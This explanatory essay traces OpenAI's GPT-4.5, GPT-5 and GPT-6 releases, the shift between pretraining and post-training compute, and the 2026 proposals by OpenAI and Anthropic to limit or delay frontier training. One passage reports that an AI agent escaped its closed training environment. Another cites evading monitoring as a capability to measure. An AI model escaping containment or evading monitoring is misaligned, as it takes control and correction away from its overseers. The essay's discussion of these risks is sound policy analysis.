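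GPT-4.5 did much worse than o1 on the tests that had made o1 famous. It scored 36.7% on the AIME, about half of what o1 scored with a single attempt, and 71.4% on GPQA. A small reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87.3% and 79.7%. Altman warned in a post that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", as Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported. According to Fortune, the model cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. At first only developers and subscribers paying $200 a month could use it, because OpenAI was short of computing capacity. The company described GPT-4.5 as "not a replacement for GPT-4o" and was not sure it would keep offering the model to developers.

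There are two explanations of why OpenAI did not call this model GPT-5. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, gave the official one to Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. He said OpenAI names its models according to a trend in which each tenfold increase in compute and efficiency brings a predictable improvement, and that this model "aligns with what 4.5 would be". He denied that the returns from scaling were falling. He attributed the long gap since GPT-4 partly to the company's work on reasoning, and said that stopping and restarting a run was normal for all its large models.

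The Information reported that Orion was not good enough, according to The Decoder's summary. Changes to pretraining that had worked on small models did not work as well on large ones, and OpenAI was running out of high-quality text from the web. In the company's video, a team member said it had been surprising how differently various parts of the work scaled, which hints at the first problem.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Improvements tend to depend on the factor by which compute increases, so a tenfold increase should bring only a little over half the gain of the seventyfold increase that Cottier estimated between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (log 10 divided by log 70 is 0.54). Employees who remembered that earlier step would therefore have found Orion disappointing even if scaling had worked exactly as Mark Chen described.

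His explanation of the name is harder to accept. If OpenAI had been following this rule, it would have known from the run's planned compute that Orion was a 4.5. The people who spoke to reporters remember that the company intended to call the model GPT-5 and renamed it when the results fell short, which is more believable. If they are right, OpenAI did carry out the training run people were asking about in April 2023, and it began about a year after Altman said it would not happen "for some time".

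## 2025 and 2026: GPT-5's release, and Altman's own proposal for limits

On 12 February 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, Altman published a new plan for GPT-5 on X. GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including o3, the successor to the reasoning model o1. GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model that did not reason in steps. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as wanting systems that "know when to think for a long time or not".

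Altman presented this as a way to simplify the product. ChatGPT's users had to choose from a long menu of models, which he said OpenAI hated as much as they did. He said the two releases would come in "weeks/months". GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later, and GPT-5 came out 176 days after his statement.

Gary Marcus thought Altman was presenting "a major retreat" in a favorable light after more data and compute alone had failed to produce a GPT-5. The recollections of people who spoke to reporters support him, since they remembered Orion as the intended GPT-5. But OpenAI also had a good technical reason to change course, as its reasoning models were already far better at math than GPT-4.5. The new definition was also much safer for the company, which already had most of the parts and could be fairly sure of finishing something it could call GPT-5.

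### What OpenAI released on 7 August 2025

The system card, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-5, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that selects between them. The selection depends on how difficult the request is, whether it needs tools, and whether the user has asked the system to think hard. OpenAI presents the two models as successors to GPT-4o and o3.

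OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says the company keeps training the router using data on when people switch models by hand, which answers they prefer, and how often the answers are correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models take over. OpenAI planned to merge all this into a single model "in the near future".

OpenAI has not said when it began training GPT-5, and a system with several separately trained parts need not have a single start date. The "next frontier model" that OpenAI announced it had begun training around May 2024 was apparently Orion, so that announcement doesn't date GPT-5's training. Outsiders have estimated how OpenAI made GPT-5 and how much compute it used, but their estimates don't give a reliable start date either.

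GPT-5 was released 877 days after GPT-4. GPT-4 had come 1,020 days after the GPT-3 paper of 28 May 2020, so the wait for GPT-5, which many people regarded as a delay, was 143 days shorter than the previous one. It probably felt longer because ChatGPT had given OpenAI a huge audience, which it lacked for most of the earlier wait.

The reception was mixed. Altman said the router had failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Many users also objected to losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The improvement seemed modest to people who had used o3 and large to those comparing GPT-5 with the GPT-4 of 2023.

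Epoch AI, the research group where Ben Cottier estimated GPT-4's compute, compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It found dramatic gains in both, but had to use different tests for each because most of the tests on which GPT-3 scored meaningfully were too easy by 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. Errors in the questions make it impossible to score much above 93% legitimately, so GPT-5 could not have improved on GPT-4 by as much.

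One measure that does cover all three models is the time horizon, estimated by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller but also took less time. Averaged over the time between releases, the horizon doubled every 197 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 189 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is practically the same pace.

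Epoch AI warns that its choice of tests is subjective. It looked for widely cited tests that were hard for the earlier model, which makes large gains more likely. But it sometimes had to use a later version of GPT-4 as the baseline, which makes GPT-5's improvement look smaller.

### "The end of the era"

Altman also predicted at MIT in April 2023 that the industry was at "the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He was referring to size in parameters, the internal numbers set during training. He thought people paid far too much attention to parameter counts, and compared this to chip makers' competition over clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s. He argued that customers wanted capable models, and that OpenAI would build several smaller models that worked together if those served customers better. GPT-5, released more than two years later, fits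 that description fairly well.

Many readers took Altman's remark about "the end of the era" to mean that making models larger had stopped working. He corrected that impression at his London meeting, saying that OpenAI's results still followed the scaling laws, which describe how a model regularly improves as its size, data and compute grow. The two remarks are compatible, because larger models could still perform better even though OpenAI could no longer enlarge them as fast as before.

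GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, is a counterexample to Altman's forecast that the industry would stop building very large models. But it did not replace GPT-4o, so his doubts about such models as products hold up better.

GPT-5 fits the prediction more closely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI has not published either model's figure, so this is an outside estimate.

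According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently took about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. The methods behind reasoning models changed this in 2024, because tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives an example with illustrative figures, in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

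OpenAI might have produced an even better model by applying the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and spare compute. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems, which people must first design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI probably pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

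This estimate covers only the final training run, and a smaller final run doesn't mean that OpenAI was doing less development overall. If earlier experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. There is also no agreed way to count the compute used when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. If GPT-5 was trained on such data, part of that compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

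If the estimate is right, OpenAI also abandoned its old numbering. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the company's video about that model, quotes a team member saying they treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment" in compute. A tenfold increase is half of that step on a logarithmic scale, which fits Mark Chen's explanation of the name GPT-4.5. By the same rule, GPT-5 would have needed ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5, rather than less.

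Other companies followed a similar path for a while. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were still growing about fivefold each year, but the largest models were often not the best.

### GPT-6 and the return of pretraining

Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Companies could multiply post-training compute quickly only because they had started from so little, and by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Once post-training makes up a large share of total compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. The group therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good data could prove the forecast wrong.

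OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but the company has given no compute figure. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher price may reflect a larger network, which costs more to run, or OpenAI may have charged more because Astra needed only a third as many tokens on coding tasks.

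On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provided better evidence by publishing measurements of the company's pretrained models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies share such figures and use perplexity as a common measure of progress.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Perplexity also indicates how well the model could compress the text, since a computer can store a well-predicted token in fewer bits.

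OpenAI tested its models on code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures, which are logarithms of perplexity and therefore equal the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

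The improvement is larger than it sounds, because GPT-4.5 had reached only 0.876. OpenAI's pretraining improved about four times as much from GPT-4 to the mathematical model as it had from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining progress was uneven. Pretraining barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from GPT-4.5. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 reached roughly GPT-4.5's level, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead. Raschka, an AI researcher and author, drew a more general conclusion in the title of his post, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

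Altman's prediction describes OpenAI fairly well from 2023 to late 2025, but badly in 2026. The forecast for GPT-6 was probably right, but the loss isn't proof of that, because better methods and data also lower the loss without extra compute.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of how the models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o uses fewer, longer tokens than GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so a per-token score could hide some of the improvement between them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. But if the chart is broadly right, GPT-5 did not need a pretrained model much better than those OpenAI already had in 2024, and it may have used one of them. If it did, its pretraining could have begun well before Altman announced the new plan.

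### "Where we need the pause", three years later

In 2023 Altman complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed their own limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become "relative to people".

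*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the two principles. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

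The proposal goes well beyond Altman's position in 2023, when he told the Senate that he saw no reason yet to stop. In the new post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. Earlier in the year, Altman and Pachocki had also called for an international body that could slow frontier development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported.

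Unlike the compute threshold that the Future of Life Institute wanted, a limit on perplexity accounts for improvements in algorithms. It is also more practical than the capability thresholds that Altman preferred in 2023, because developers can forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs before they start a large one.

But perplexity says nothing about post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his first objection when he replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures he used, in which a lower loss means better prediction and a higher index means a more capable model:

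| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 are more capable. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses while their index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

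At MIT, Altman had made much the same criticism of the pause letter, saying it left out the "other things on top of GPT-4". A limit based only on perplexity would leave those things out too. He and Brockman describe perplexity as one shared measure, and Pachocki's proposal allows for others, so they can answer the objection by adding a measure of what models can do after post-training.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the measured loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Even honest companies measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade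 monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity alone could slow progress. It studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models, with a range of 35% to 75%. A perfectly enforced limit would therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. A limit would presumably slow them less if it moved all their effort into post-training, as Kaplan fears.

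Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The pause letter was also vague about enforcement, but it specified a starting point, GPT-4, and a length of time.

### Anthropic's delay

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its internal numbers) from theft and to better align its goals and behaviour with what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei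 said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

This is much more precise than Altman's "we are not and won't for some time". Amodei named the stage of training, the month it would begin and the work to be done first. In January, people can ask whether Anthropic has started and whether it has met the higher standard. Altman's listeners in 2023 had no such date until he gave the Senate a six-month timeframe.

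Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access could plausibly tell whether a large pretraining run was under way, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in April 2023.

The delay is still less than a quarter of what the pause letter asked for, and it binds only one company. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very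 small would take many years of slower development.
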